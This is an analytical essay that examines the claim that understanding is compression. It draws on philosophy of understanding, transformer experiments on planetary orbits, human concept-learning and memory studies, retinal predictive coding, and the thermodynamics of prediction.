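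Wilkenfeld's main example is a logic student who has just crammed for an exam. She may be able to recite more facts about logic than her teacher, including a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised. The teacher remembers a few basic facts and strategies, and rebuilds the proof when he needs it. As a graduate student, Wilkenfeld knew someone who had learned an entire proof by heart to save time in an exam, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step in the middle.

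The definition compares people, so it allows for slight understanding. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he is late because a meeting ran long. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can also work out why it probably ran long and how he felt. Someone who only knows which expert to ask has almost no understanding by this definition, because the representation is in the expert's head.

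One critic suggested that this definition depends entirely on usefulness and not at all on compression. Wilkenfeld replies that understanding means applying what one knows to new cases, so the ratio of what one can produce to what one stores must matter. But his example compares a person who can derive one new consequence of a theory with a person who can produce whole new proofs, and they differ in what they produce. If two mechanics diagnosed every fault equally well, one from 50 principles and the other from 80, the first would understand engines better by this definition. Perhaps she would, but the only practical difference is that she has less to remember.

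### Kepler and the stenographer

The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler condensed the records into three laws. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, sweep out equal areas in equal times, and take longer to orbit the further they are from the Sun. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. His book is also much shorter than the original, but he has learned nothing about the planets.

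Suppose the catalogue gives 1,000 positions of Venus, with two coordinates each. Under Kepler's laws, six numbers fix the orbit of Venus, and if we also know the Earth's orbit, we need to store only a small correction for each position. If Brahe then adds another 1,000 positions, the shorthand version doubles in length, while Kepler's grows only by the new corrections. Kepler could also have roughly predicted the new positions.

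Read literally, Wilkenfeld's definition seems to imply that the stenographer understands the planets better than Brahe, since he can produce the same positions from a shorter representation. Wilkenfeld considers a similar case, a rule that abbreviates a run of similar symbols in a proof. He answers that his definition concerns compression as people would actually use it, and that nobody could store a proof that way. But people do use shorthand. Wilkenfeld could instead say that astronomers want to know future positions, which the shorthand can't supply. That gives the right verdict, but then prediction separates Kepler from the stenographer, and the number of bits saved no longer matters.

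### A table of every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and replies with the next line. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, not only on what the answers are. In the late 1990s David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed that the test should also require the machine to have a compressed representation of the subject it talks about.

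Nobody could build Block's machine. Sensible English carries about one bit per letter, so if the judge types only 500 letters, the table needs entries for about 2^500 inputs. That is more than 10^150, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Any real machine that passes a long and open test must produce its answers from something far shorter than the table. The extra requirement matters more for short tests, such as an exam whose questions have leaked, where a stored list of answers may be enough to pass.

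A judge couldn't check the requirement by conversation. If a compact program gives exactly the same answers as the table, that program is a short description of the table's contents. Only the table as stored in the machine is long, so somebody would have to look inside the machine to check.

The table's length may not be why the machine lacks understanding, either. An engineer could shrink the table with a general-purpose compressor and have the machine unpack the relevant entry after each question. As with the stenographer, the representation would be shorter, but it is hard to see why the machine would understand any more than before.

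### Compression as a shadow

Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. A novice driver may know that she should pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic also knows that fluid circulates between the engine and the radiator and that a faulty thermostat can block it, so he can work out what will happen in cases nobody has taught him. Such a model makes events less surprising, and what it predicts doesn't have to be stored separately. On this view, compression is the "representational shadow" of understanding. Chaitin's slogan is right if it means that understanding characteristically makes compression possible, but not if it means that they are the same thing.

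They write the ideal goal of a mind that forms models as minimising

L(D_future | M) + λ L(M).

L is a length in bits and M is the model. This is the MDL sum, except that it uses future data and λ sets the weight given to simplicity. Nobody has future data, so in practice a mind minimises the same sum for past data.

Queloz and Beckmann also ask why people prize understanding that fits into a few principles. Limited memory explains why a model must be small enough to use, but they think the further preference for a few principles has social causes. We can rarely watch a doctor handle enough unusual cases to know whether she is competent, so we ask her to explain her reasoning and take a good explanation as a sign that we can trust her. An expert therefore has to show her understanding in a short conversation, and a teacher has to pass it on in words. Both are easier with a few general principles.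 They expect a system trained only for accuracy to develop "opaque understanding", which means that it predicts accurately with a model too complicated to explain. They see this in neural networks and large climate models.

This story is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it. Neural networks don't settle the matter, because computers differ from people both in having no pupils and in having plenty of memory. A better test would compare people who learn a skill in order to teach it with people who learn it only for their own use. If the story is true, the compactness of human theories is weak evidence that compression helps every mind, because a solitary mind with a large memory would have much less reason to look for three laws.

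One of the objections the paper answers is that a zip program compresses text without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program does exploit repeated strings and frequent symbols, which is why Delétang's team could use gzip to generate crude images. The stenographer likewise exploits patterns in Brahe's notation. On this view, every compression depends on some structure, and we should ask whether that structure is in the planets or in the way somebody wrote about them. The same question applies to language models, which might pick up facts about the world or only regularities in the wording.

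Another objection comes from logic. One can define "and", "or" and "not" from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke ("not both"), and propositional logic then needs only one axiom, but few people find this system easier to understand. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the stroke shortens the list of connectives but lengthens everything written with it, so the total gets worse. "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and they write "A if and only if B" with twelve letters, though six are enough, compared with two in the ordinary version. Their reply holds only if nobody introduces abbreviations. Defining "or" takes a few symbols once, and after that sentences using it are as short as before. The stroke is an unhelpful starting point, but the bits saved or lost are too few to explain why.

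Some wisdom can't be put into words, such as a chess grandmaster's sense of a position. Queloz and Beckmann answer that a mental model can be tacit, and that success in new cases is evidence of compression. This makes their thesis hard to refute, because any skill that transfers to new cases counts as evidence for it.

Their account is also closer to the identity claim than the word "shadow" suggests. They define a model as a *deeper* understanding if it is more compressed, more accurate or more widely applicable. If compression were only a by-product, a shorter model with the same accuracy and scope shouldn't count as deeper. They might reply that shorter models are easier to teach, but that is a reason to prefer such models and doesn't show that they contain more insight.

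### Data already seen

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles that CompressARC attempts, objects that compression concerns data already seen, while intelligence must deal with new situations. On his view, someone could compress the past perfectly and still be helpless when circumstances change.

Defenders can answer that compressing the past is a good way to prepare for new cases. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) appeals to results from 1982 that resemble the Occam theorem. Wilkenfeld thinks that saving memory is a small benefit of compression and that the larger one is keeping us from mistaking noise for a pattern. Queloz and Beckmann add that the sum of bits favours theories with a wide scope. Kepler's laws compress the positions of planets, but Newton's also compress those of moons, comets and falling bodies.

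The reply works for new cases from a familiar source, the only cases such theorems cover, but Chollet's worry is about cases from unfamiliar sources. Newton's laws applied to comets because gravity acts on comets as it does on planets, and no amount of compressing Brahe's tables could have guaranteed that.

Wilkenfeld concedes a point that supports Chollet. He discusses 22 data points that could be summarised with either a simple curve plus a list of errors or a much more complicated curve. He accepts that the complicated curve gives more understanding if we want to understand only those points. The simple curve is better only because we also care about the rest of the world. So the data at hand don't determine which compression counts as understanding. Even *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), a machine-learning paper subtitled "Compression Is All There Is?", ends by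 calling it "merely the very first step" towards general intelligence.

### A network that predicts orbits

Sutskever has argued that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on planets. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It predicted very well, even for solar systems it had never seen. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which every planet stays where it is.

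By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had learned something like this law, it should have needed only a few examples of forces to predict the rest. The researchers trained it further on 1% of the forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the other 99% were poor.

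They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, so distance had no effect. For comparison, they ran the same search on predictions from a very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and relied on the two most similar examples. This time the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

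In a related experiment, the researchers trained networks on the board game Othello. The networks' preferred next move was legal more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but frequently in a way that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The networks seem to have learned mainly what they needed to predict the next move.

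These results count against the idea that low log loss on the next symbol is enough for understanding. They count less against Chaitin, who also includes the program's length when measuring compression. The simulated positions would take about 32 gigabytes as a plain list of numbers, and the network's parameters take about 0.2 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the network does compress the data. But a program that calculates ellipses from a few numbers per planet would be far shorter than the network. Chaitin could say the network understands the planets' motion badly because it compresses their positions badly compared with Kepler's ellipses.

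The test was also harder than it looks. The researchers generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation and ignored the pull of the planets on one another. Kepler's laws were therefore enough to predict all the orbits the network was given, and its training never rewarded it for learning more. Kepler knew no law of gravitation and would have failed the test on forces. But this doesn't fully explain the network's failure. In another test, where the right answers were simple functions of masses, positions and velocities, it often gave similar answers for systems in very different states.

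It is also nearly impossible to infer a light planet's mass from its path, and the force depends on that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two forces from each test system in the further training. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was wrong again, with a force that fell exponentially with distance.

The network may have failed partly because of how it received its data. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and before training the network treats neighbouring bins as unrelated. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that a network needs three built-in assumptions to learn Newton's mechanics, including that space is smooth, and uses them to correct the failures. If so, the experiment shows that good prediction can come without the underlying law, but not that it usually does.

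### Definitions stacked on definitions

Mathematicians shorten what they write by defining new terms, then use those terms to define others. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that this distinguishes the mathematics people value from the vast number of other valid deductions. In their model, a piece of mathematics is a string of basic symbols, and a definition is a name for part of a string.

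If the only symbol is 1, the number 999 takes 999 symbols. If we add symbols for ten and a hundred, it takes 27, nine of each kind. With five added symbols, for the powers of ten from ten to a hundred thousand, we can write any number below a million in at most 54 symbols. If we instead had a symbol for every square number, four would always be enough, because every number is the sum of at most four squares, but we would have to remember nearly 1,000 different symbols for the numbers below a million.

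Names help much less when the order of the symbols matters and any order is allowed. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 letters that use only a and b. But 1,000 names can form only 1000^s strings of s names, so most of the letter strings still take at least 100 names to write. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names grows only polynomially with the length of the strings they stand for, the names can't shorten every string by more than a constant factor.

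The researchers conclude that human mathematics behaves like the numbers and not like the arbitrary strings, even though order matters in a proof, and that it is therefore a very small part of all formal mathematics. Their evidence comes from MathLib, a library of hundreds of thousands of definitions, lemmas and theorems for Lean, a program that checks proofs. They compared the length of each entry as written with its length after replacing every name by its definition, down to the basic symbols. The written length was about the same however many layers of definitions an entry had, while the expanded length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest entry expanded to about 10^104 symbols.

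This doubling would occur in any subject where each entry uses two entries from the layer below, because an entry's full length counts a definition again each time it occurs. A large software library would presumably show similar growth. The figure of 10^104 shows how heavily mathematicians reuse definitions, but not how much information the theorem contains, since the whole library fits on an ordinary computer.

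Knowing a short statement isn't enough to understand it. A student can recite a one-line theorem without being able to explain any of its terms. Under Wilkenfeld's definition, she would count as understanding only what she can rebuild from the theorem.

Aksenov and colleagues hope that their measures will guide AI systems towards interesting mathematics, such as short statements with enormous proofs. They also write that compressible mathematics "suits our minds". An AI with a much larger memory might find other regions just as interesting. But the full length of the longest entry, 10^104, far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical mind could write it out in full, and any mind that wanted to use it would need definitions of some kind.

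## Experiments on human and animal minds

People can hold only about four to nine unrelated items in working memory, so finding a shorter description of what they have to remember should let them remember more. Psychologists have tested this by comparing the length of the description something needs with how hard people find it to learn. Neuroscientists have recorded signals from animals' eyes to measure how much of the information the cells keep helps predict the future.

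### Concepts with long definitions

Imagine cartoon amoebas whose nucleus is large or small, round or square, and dark or light. There are eight possible amoebas, and each of these rules picks out four of them:

- The nucleus is large.
- The nucleus is large and round, or small and square.
- The nucleus has an odd number of the features "large", "round" and "dark".

The Boolean complexity of a concept is the number of times features are mentioned in the shortest formula that defines it using only "and", "or" and "not". It is one for the first rule, four for the second and ten for the third. The psychologist Jacob Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), found that people have more difficulty learning concepts with higher Boolean complexity. He tested all 41 types of concept with three or four features and two, three or four members, treating concepts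 as the same type if they differ only in which feature or value plays which part.

In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the experiment, Chater (2000) described how people had to learn to tell members of an amoeba "species" from non-members. He thought the result was important but asked how far it would extend beyond such logical categories. Fass and Feldman (2002) went further in *Categorization Under Complexity*, testing a wide range of two-dimensional concepts, some very irregular, and found that MDL accounted well for people's performance.

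Most theories of concept learning at the time held that people store examples and compare new objects with them, without summarising anything. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* presents the effect of complexity as evidence against such theories, but stored examples could produce the same ranking for the three rules above. Under the first rule, an amoeba with a large nucleus stays in its category two times out of three when we change one of its features. Under the second rule an amoeba stays one time in three, and under the third it never does. Someone who judged new amoebas by their resemblance to remembered ones would also find the third rule hardest. To separate the two explanations, researchers need concepts for which resemblance and formula length predict different rankings.

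The counts also depend on the language, since the third rule would be short in a language with a word for "odd". Kemp, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, complains that many researchers explain a rule's difficulty by its length in a "language of thought", but few say what that language contains. His experiments suggest that the language handles statements about all or some objects more easily than statements about all or some features. "Some other amoeba is larger" should then be easier to think than "there is some feature that these amoebas share".

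### A small language for tones

Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, specified a language for describing sequences of two tones. It has one instruction for staying on the same tone, one for changing to the other tone, and a way to repeat any group of instructions, including groups that already contain repetitions. Each instruction adds to the length of a description, and each repetition adds as much as the digits needed to write the number of repeats. The complexity of a sequence is the length of its shortest description. The researchers had designed the language for sequences of positions on an octagon, so they didn't invent it to fit the new data.

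Participants heard a sequence of high and low tones repeatedly and had to respond when one tone was wrong. The first experiment used ten sequences of 16 tones, with complexities from 6 to 23. The researchers combined speed and errors into a single score, which had a correlation of 0.98 with complexity. For the most complex sequences, participants noticed only 41% of the wrong tones. With 12 tones, the correlation fell to 0.63. With six tones, complexity made no difference once the researchers excluded AAAAAA, which people can monitor without remembering any order.

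Six tones fit into working memory uncompressed, so people had no need to compress them. Each extra unit of complexity worsened the score by about 1 millisecond for six tones, 11 for eight, 24 for twelve and 52 for sixteen. People apparently compress more as they run out of working memory, so this result gives no reason to expect a mind with plenty of memory to compress.

Participants also didn't seem to find the shortest descriptions. In this language, the shortest description of ABBAAB divides it into three pairs, AB, BA and AB, each consisting of a tone and a change, which gives the sequence a complexity of 5. This description splits the runs BB and AA, but people seem to group identical tones first. When Planton and his co-authors allowed only descriptions that keep runs whole, the complexity of ABBAAB rose to 9, and the revised measure predicted performance better than the original.

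Other measures of complexity did worse. AABB repeated four times was the least compressible of the sequences under Lempel–Ziv compression, although people found it about as easy as any. How well description length fits memory therefore depends on the language chosen. Planton and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a tiny sample of the possible long sequences, and that another measure might do best on a different sample. For sequences of six and eight tones, they avoided this problem by testing all the suitable ones, and their measures still did best.

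Listeners might instead learn only how often each tone follows the other, and notice rare transitions. Transition frequency explained part of the performance in most of the experiments, and for six-tone sequences it predicted performance where complexity did not. For 16-tone sequences it added nothing once the statistical model included complexity, although it did when the researchers excluded transitions that never occurred in the correct sequence. So people do more than track transitions, but we can't tell from the experiments whether they keep what is shortest or what helps them predict. The same sequence kept repeating, so anyone who had stored all of it, in any form, could predict every tone.

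A fifth experiment repeated the test with eight-item sequences of pictures as well as sounds, and found the effect in both. In *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023) looked for the same compression in brain activity. This follow-up is by largely the same group as the original study, so it is not an independent check.

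People may remember regular material better without storing it in a shorter form. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes an experiment in which people briefly saw four circles, each with two coloured rings, and then had to recall the colour of one ring. They did better on pairs of colours that had often appeared together, and the number of items they seemed able to hold rose during the experiment. One explanation is that they stored each familiar pair as a single unit. Another is redintegration, which means repairing a faded memory using general knowledge. If blue usually surrounds red, someone who remembers only the blue can guess the red. Only the first explanation implies that a familiar pair leaves more room in memory for the rest of the display, so a better test is how well people recall the unfamiliar pairs shown with it.

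### The simplest explanation or the likeliest

In 2003 Chater and Paul Vitányi proposed that perception and learning are both searches for simplicity. In their theory, the mind looks for the shortest description of what the senses deliver, whether it is perceiving a shape or learning a rule. The older rival view goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who thought that we perceive whatever is most likely to have caused our sensations.

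When a disc exactly fills the missing corner of a square, we see a whole square behind the disc. According to the simplicity theory, this is because "a square behind a disc" is a shorter description than one that also specifies a curved notch. According to the likelihood theory, it is because a notched square would rarely fit the disc so exactly by chance. But if such a coincidence has a probability of one in 1,000, an ideal code spends 10 bits on it, so both theories favor the whole square to the same degree. Any code for hypotheses amounts to a prior, and vice versa, so an experiment that confirms one theory will also confirm some version of the other.

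The description-length and probability accounts become separate theories only if researchers set the lengths and the probabilities independently, for example by counting how often shapes overlap in photographs and taking the lengths from a different task. In 2008, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, including Feldman, explained the learning of logical rules as Bayesian inference. People who learn short rules faster may therefore be minimising description length, or they may consider those rules more probable.

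The experiments with tones give the simplicity theory a little more support, because a limit on storage easily explains why complexity stops mattering for six tones, while a theory about probabilities alone doesn't. But such a limit is a weaker claim than Chater and Vitányi's, since it doesn't imply that the brain looks for short descriptions when it has storage to spare.

### Human categories and those of language models

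Categories also save memory. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can guess that it has feathers without having stored that fact separately. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models form the same categories as people. They digitised three psychological studies from the 1970s, in which people had judged 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared those judgements with more than 40 models. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space, so the researchers used a standard method called *k*-means to group nearby words.

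These groups matched the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. But the models mostly failed to capture which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. For most models, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and the closeness of the words was below 0.2.

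Shani and colleagues then gave every set of categories a score,

(bits that the category gives about the item) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their category),

with β set to 1. Low scores are better, and the models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively and lose shades of meaning, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these are more useful for flexible reasoning.

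The score is not enough to support this conclusion. The method that forms the models' groups minimizes the second term, and the distances in that term come from the models themselves. Suppose a model places four animals along a line mainly by size, with a robin at 1, a bat at 2, an ostrich at 9 and a horse at 10. People would group the robin with the ostrich and the bat with the horse. Both groupings have two pairs, so the first term is 1 bit either way, but the average squared distance is 16 for the human categories and 0.25 for the model's groups. The human categories therefore score much worse, although they are just as short and anyone interested in biology would prefer them.

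The score shows that human categories don't follow the distances between items in the models' representations, but it can't show that people compress less. Shani and her co-authors also found no correlation between a model's score and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The poor match with human ratings of typicality is better evidence that the models are missing something. Shani and her co-authors adapted their score from the information bottleneck, but they had no external variable to define which information was relevant, so they used closeness within a category instead. In experiments on vision, researchers can use the future stimulus as that variable.

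### What the eye sends to the brain

The retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, receives far more information than it can pass on. In the 1950s and early 1960s, Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow suggested that the senses deal with this by removing redundancy, an idea known as the efficient-coding hypothesis. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* explains that neighbouring points of a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so a visual system would waste resources if it reported every point separately. Efficiency here means making good use of a limited channel, which is not the same as saving energy.

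There is good evidence that retinas remove redundancy. In *A Retinal Circuit Generating a Dynamic Predictive Code for Oriented Features*, Johnston, Seibel and colleagues (2019) studied ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. They found a circuit that lets individual ganglion cells pass on only the first burst of activity when a pattern with a certain orientation appears, and suppresses the redundant activity that follows.

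In this scheme, which neuroscientists call predictive coding, a circuit signals what it failed to predict. If a bar moves steadily across the scene, a purely predictive code sends nothing while the bar stays on course, but an animal trying to catch the bar needs its position and speed. *Optimal prediction and natural scene statistics in the retina* (2015) therefore calls predictive coding and the optimal coding of predictive information mostly opposed theories. A random flicker is surprising but useless for forecasting, so a circuit should report it only under predictive coding. Under both theories, the circuit would report a sudden change of direction. Price and Gavornik (2022), in *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, warn that researchers use the same terms for different things.

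A brain that remembered every earlier signal could still work out where a steadily moving bar is, as a decompressor rebuilds a file. But it would need extra memory and time, and the current signal would not help. *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation (2007)* describes a search for theories that take some account of the value of information, which efficient coding ignores.

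In *Predictive information in a sensory population*, Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013) tested such a theory. They placed retinas from salamander larvae on a grid of electrodes and showed them a dark bar that moved as if on a spring, with random kicks. The bar's future was partly predictable, and the researchers could calculate the most information about it that any given number of bits about the past could provide. The amount actually provided depends on what those bits describe. For example, 0.42 bits mainly about the bar's position give 0.40 bits about the next moment, while 0.42 bits mainly about its speed give only 0.18.

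To measure how much information the cells carried about the future, the researchers made 30 futures and joined 100 different pasts to each. Any response that depended on which future was coming carried information about it. One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the past, which could yield at most 0.097 bits about the future. The group reached 98% of that limit (± 39 percentage points). Each of the 53 recorded cells belonged to at least one group that came close to its limit.

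Palmer and colleagues conclude that the retina extracts the bits that allow the most prediction. Their evidence shows that some groups of cells can be nearly optimal, but it is weaker for the retina as a whole, because many groups were not close to the limit. Each cell belongs to more than 270,000 possible groups of five, and because the measurements are so uncertain, a search through many groups will find some that look better than they are. The researchers suggest that the brain may use only certain groups for prediction, but they didn't observe which ones it uses. The bar was also much simpler than anything a salamander hunts. Still, the result is hard to explain if the cells only remove redundancy.

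Later recordings also suggest a division of labour. In a conference abstract, *Synergy in the encoding of a moving bar by a retina*, Chen, Lin and Chen (2020) found that only some cells in bullfrog retinas were predictive. In *Predictive information as an organization principle for both sensory and cortical circuitry*, Wang, Segev and colleagues (2018) applied the idea of predictive information to flies and the mammalian cortex, using detailed computer reconstructions of the circuits.

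Chalk, Marre and Tkačik (2018), in *Toward a unified theory of efficient, predictive, and sparse coding*, worked out when representing the past efficiently and predicting the future require different codes. When there is little noise, an efficient code for the past always makes successive responses less alike, while a code for the future may make them less or more alike, depending on the input. For instance, if the input combines a slow movement with a fast flicker, averaging over several moments improves the prediction, and successive responses become more alike because their averages overlap. For natural movies, the two goals also lead to cells that respond differently to motion. The researchers suggest that the variety of real neurons may reflect several goals and constraints, with different types of cell serving different ones.

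Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, compared the goals directly. They trained artificial retinas of 400 spiking units on natural movies. One version had to reproduce the current frame from its latest spikes, and the others had to produce a future frame. The design was otherwise the same, and the training penalized every version for activity that would use energy in an animal. The researchers then used the units' activity to predict recordings from macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders.

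The versions trained to predict fit better in all four species. The fit improved as they predicted further ahead, was best somewhere between 56 and 128 milliseconds, and then got worse. An animal needs roughly that long to react, so if its retina reported only the present, the information would be out of date by the time the animal acted. When a regular series of flashes stopped, some units of the predicting version also responded at about the time the next flash was due. Some real ganglion cells do this too, but the version trained on the current frame showed almost no such response.

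This is the strongest evidence so far that prediction shapes the retina more than reproducing the present does. But the version trained on the current frame is only one form of efficient coding. In real retinas, the patches of the scene that cells respond to fit together like tiles, and some earlier models of efficient coding reproduce this better than Taylor and colleagues' model. The researchers also chose the size of the energy penalty to make the units look as much like real cells as possible. When they removed the penalty from the predicting version, its units responded to broad, indistinct patches, so prediction alone was not enough to produce retina-like units. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future models combine prediction with efficient coding of the present.

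## Whether survival and successful action select for compression

If evolution made retinas predictive, accurate forecasts must have helped animals survive and reproduce. For a very simple organism, we can calculate how much a forecast increases its number of descendants, and the increase depends on the forecast's log loss.

### Seeds that bet on the weather

In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs analysed a gambler who divides all her money among the horses in every race. Each race multiplies her wealth by the fraction she staked on the winner, times the odds. The logarithm of her wealth therefore changes by log₂(odds) − log₂(1/fraction). The second term is the log loss of a forecaster who uses her stakes as probabilities. She can't change the odds, so her wealth grows fastest in the long run if her stakes match the horses' true chances of winning.

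The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann applied this reasoning to organisms. For example, an annual plant might make ten seeds in a place where four years in five are wet. Some of the seeds survive only in wet years, and the rest only in dry years. The table tracks the descendants of a single plant for different splits between the two kinds of seed.

| Seeds for wet years | Growth in a wet year | Growth in a dry year | Descendants after eight wet years and two dry ones |
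|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | × 8 | × 2 | 67 million |
| 5 of 10 | × 5 | × 5 | 9.8 million |
| 10 of 10 | × 10 | × 0 | 0 |

The plant that matches the odds loses an average of 0.72 bits of growth a year, the entropy of the weather, while the plant with an even split loses 1 bit. The difference of 0.28 bits a year compounds to a nearly sevenfold difference after ten years. If the plant could sense the coming weather, it would make all ten seeds of the right kind and recover the 0.72 bits. A less reliable cue adds as many bits of growth as it provides bits of information about the weather.

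Natural selection can find the right proportion without any plant keeping a record. Suppose several lineages divide their seeds in different proportions. Each year, a lineage's share of the population is multiplied by its fraction of suitable seeds, just as the mixture of weather forecasters updated its weights. The whole population therefore never falls far behind its best lineage. But this process doesn't favour short descriptions. If one plant needs 500 genes to fix a proportion that another fixes with five, both lineages grow at the same rate unless the extra genes slow the first one's growth.

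The link between growth and log loss also requires that the whole population has the same weather and that every unsuitable seed dies. If more than a quarter of the unsuitable seeds survive, the plant does best to make only wet-year seeds. It also does best to make only these if its seeds scatter over many fields with separate weather, because four fifths of the fields are then wet every year. In both cases the plant only needs to get right which weather is more common, and a calibrated forecast gives it no further benefit.

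Where the assumptions do hold, a lineage grows faster when it forecasts better. A perfectly compressed record of the last thousand years of weather would help the lineage only if it led to better forecasts.

### What useless memory costs

Physics gives another reason why selection might favour prediction. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, studied a system, such as a molecule, in contact with a heat bath while a changing signal pushes it from one state to another. The system's memory is the number of bits its state carries about the present signal, and its predictive power is the number of bits the same state carries about the next one. They proved that, on average,

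work lost when the signal changes = kT ln 2 × (memory − predictive power),

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. They call the difference in brackets nostalgia. At room temperature, each bit of nostalgia costs about 17 thousandths of an electronvolt, roughly a thirtieth of what a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel.

Suppose the signal has two equally common values and stays the same four times out of five, and the molecule's state always matches it. The memory is 1 bit and the predictive power is 0.28 bits, so the molecule wastes 0.72 bits' worth of work at every step. It would waste the full bit's worth if each value of the signal were set by a fair coin toss, and none if the signal never changed.

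This favours lossy compression that keeps information relevant to the future and discards the rest. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) concludes that any sufficiently efficient system must encode a compressed, predictive representation of its environment. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) infers that an efficient system must build, at least implicitly, a model that is not overly complex.

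However, a system that ignores the signal has no memory and hence no nostalgia. Still and her co-authors answer that biological functions require some correspondence between organism and environment, so the memory can't be zero. That is reasonable, but then the organism needs memory because of what it has to do, and thermodynamics only penalises the surplus. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) similarly points out that thermodynamics alone doesn't specify which learned distinctions are relevant. For the missing criterion, it draws on work by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, who count information as meaningful to a system if the system needs it to go on existing.

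Whether the penalty affects survival also depends on its size. Nostalgia sets a minimum for the energy lost, and the system loses more as it settles after each change. According to *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018), the minimum is close to the actual loss when the system settles quickly and the signal drives it strongly. Still's team point out that some molecular motors come close to 100% efficiency, so at that scale even small losses may affect survival. In a brain, the minimum loss can hardly matter. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at the minimum energy per bit would cover about 7 × 10²¹ bits of nostalgia per second. Nerve signals use far more energy than the minimum, and that may well push brains to save energy, but the amount they use depends on how nerve cells work and doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem also assumes that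 the system has no effect on the signal, which excludes any animal that acts on its surroundings.

### From survival to compression

In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) try to derive the need for compression from survival in general. They argue that a system can persist only if it predicts, and can predict with limited resources only if it compresses. In their account, selection then favours the most efficient compression, which leads the system to discover the process that generates the data, so its model matches reality. They consider each step necessary, which would make intelligence the inevitable result of persistence in an uncertain but structured world.

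They argue that survival requires prediction because a system resists decay only by acting non-randomly, which is impossible without prediction. But a root that always grows downwards acts non-randomly without needing to forecast anything. One could count the root's evolved tendency to grow downwards as a prediction, but then "prediction" covers any fit between an organism and its surroundings, and the argument can't get from prediction to compression, because the root has no stream of observations to compress.

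Their formal version of this link fails for a simpler reason. It requires that the information a system's past observations carry about the future, divided by the number of future steps, stay above zero as that number goes to infinity. A thousand yes-or-no observations can carry at most 1,000 bits about the future. That is at most a tenth of a bit per step over 10,000 steps, a thousandth over a million, and zero in the limit. Taken literally, the proposition implies that nothing with a finite record of such observations survives. A safer claim is that the past observations of most surviving animals carry some information about their future.

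The link from prediction to compression depends on limited memory. Observations keep accumulating, so no finite system can store them all, and the length of its model becomes negligible compared with the total entropy of what it has observed. This is correct, but an animal that forgets everything after a minute stays within the limits of its memory as well as Kepler did. Limited memory forces a system to discard information, but whether the system also looks for regularities depends on whether they help it.

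Dittrich and Kinne measure how well a system compresses by dividing the bits it keeps about the future by the bits it keeps about the past. With the coin of unknown bias, someone who counts the heads in 1,000 tosses keeps about 10 bits, of which 4.4 bear on later tosses, and so scores 0.44. Someone who remembers only whether heads or tails were in the majority keeps one bit, nearly all of which bears on later tosses, and scores about 0.96, but makes much worse forecasts. Dittrich and Kinne avoid this problem in one place by comparing only systems with the same amount of memory, but then the system with the most predictive information always scores highest.

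The most original part of their argument is that, in the long run, only models of causes can compress efficiently. They compare the rule "swans are white" with an account of how genes control the pigment in feathers. The rule saves bits at first, but needs a growing list of exceptions for black swans, grey cygnets and albinos. The genetic account explains this variation without getting longer.

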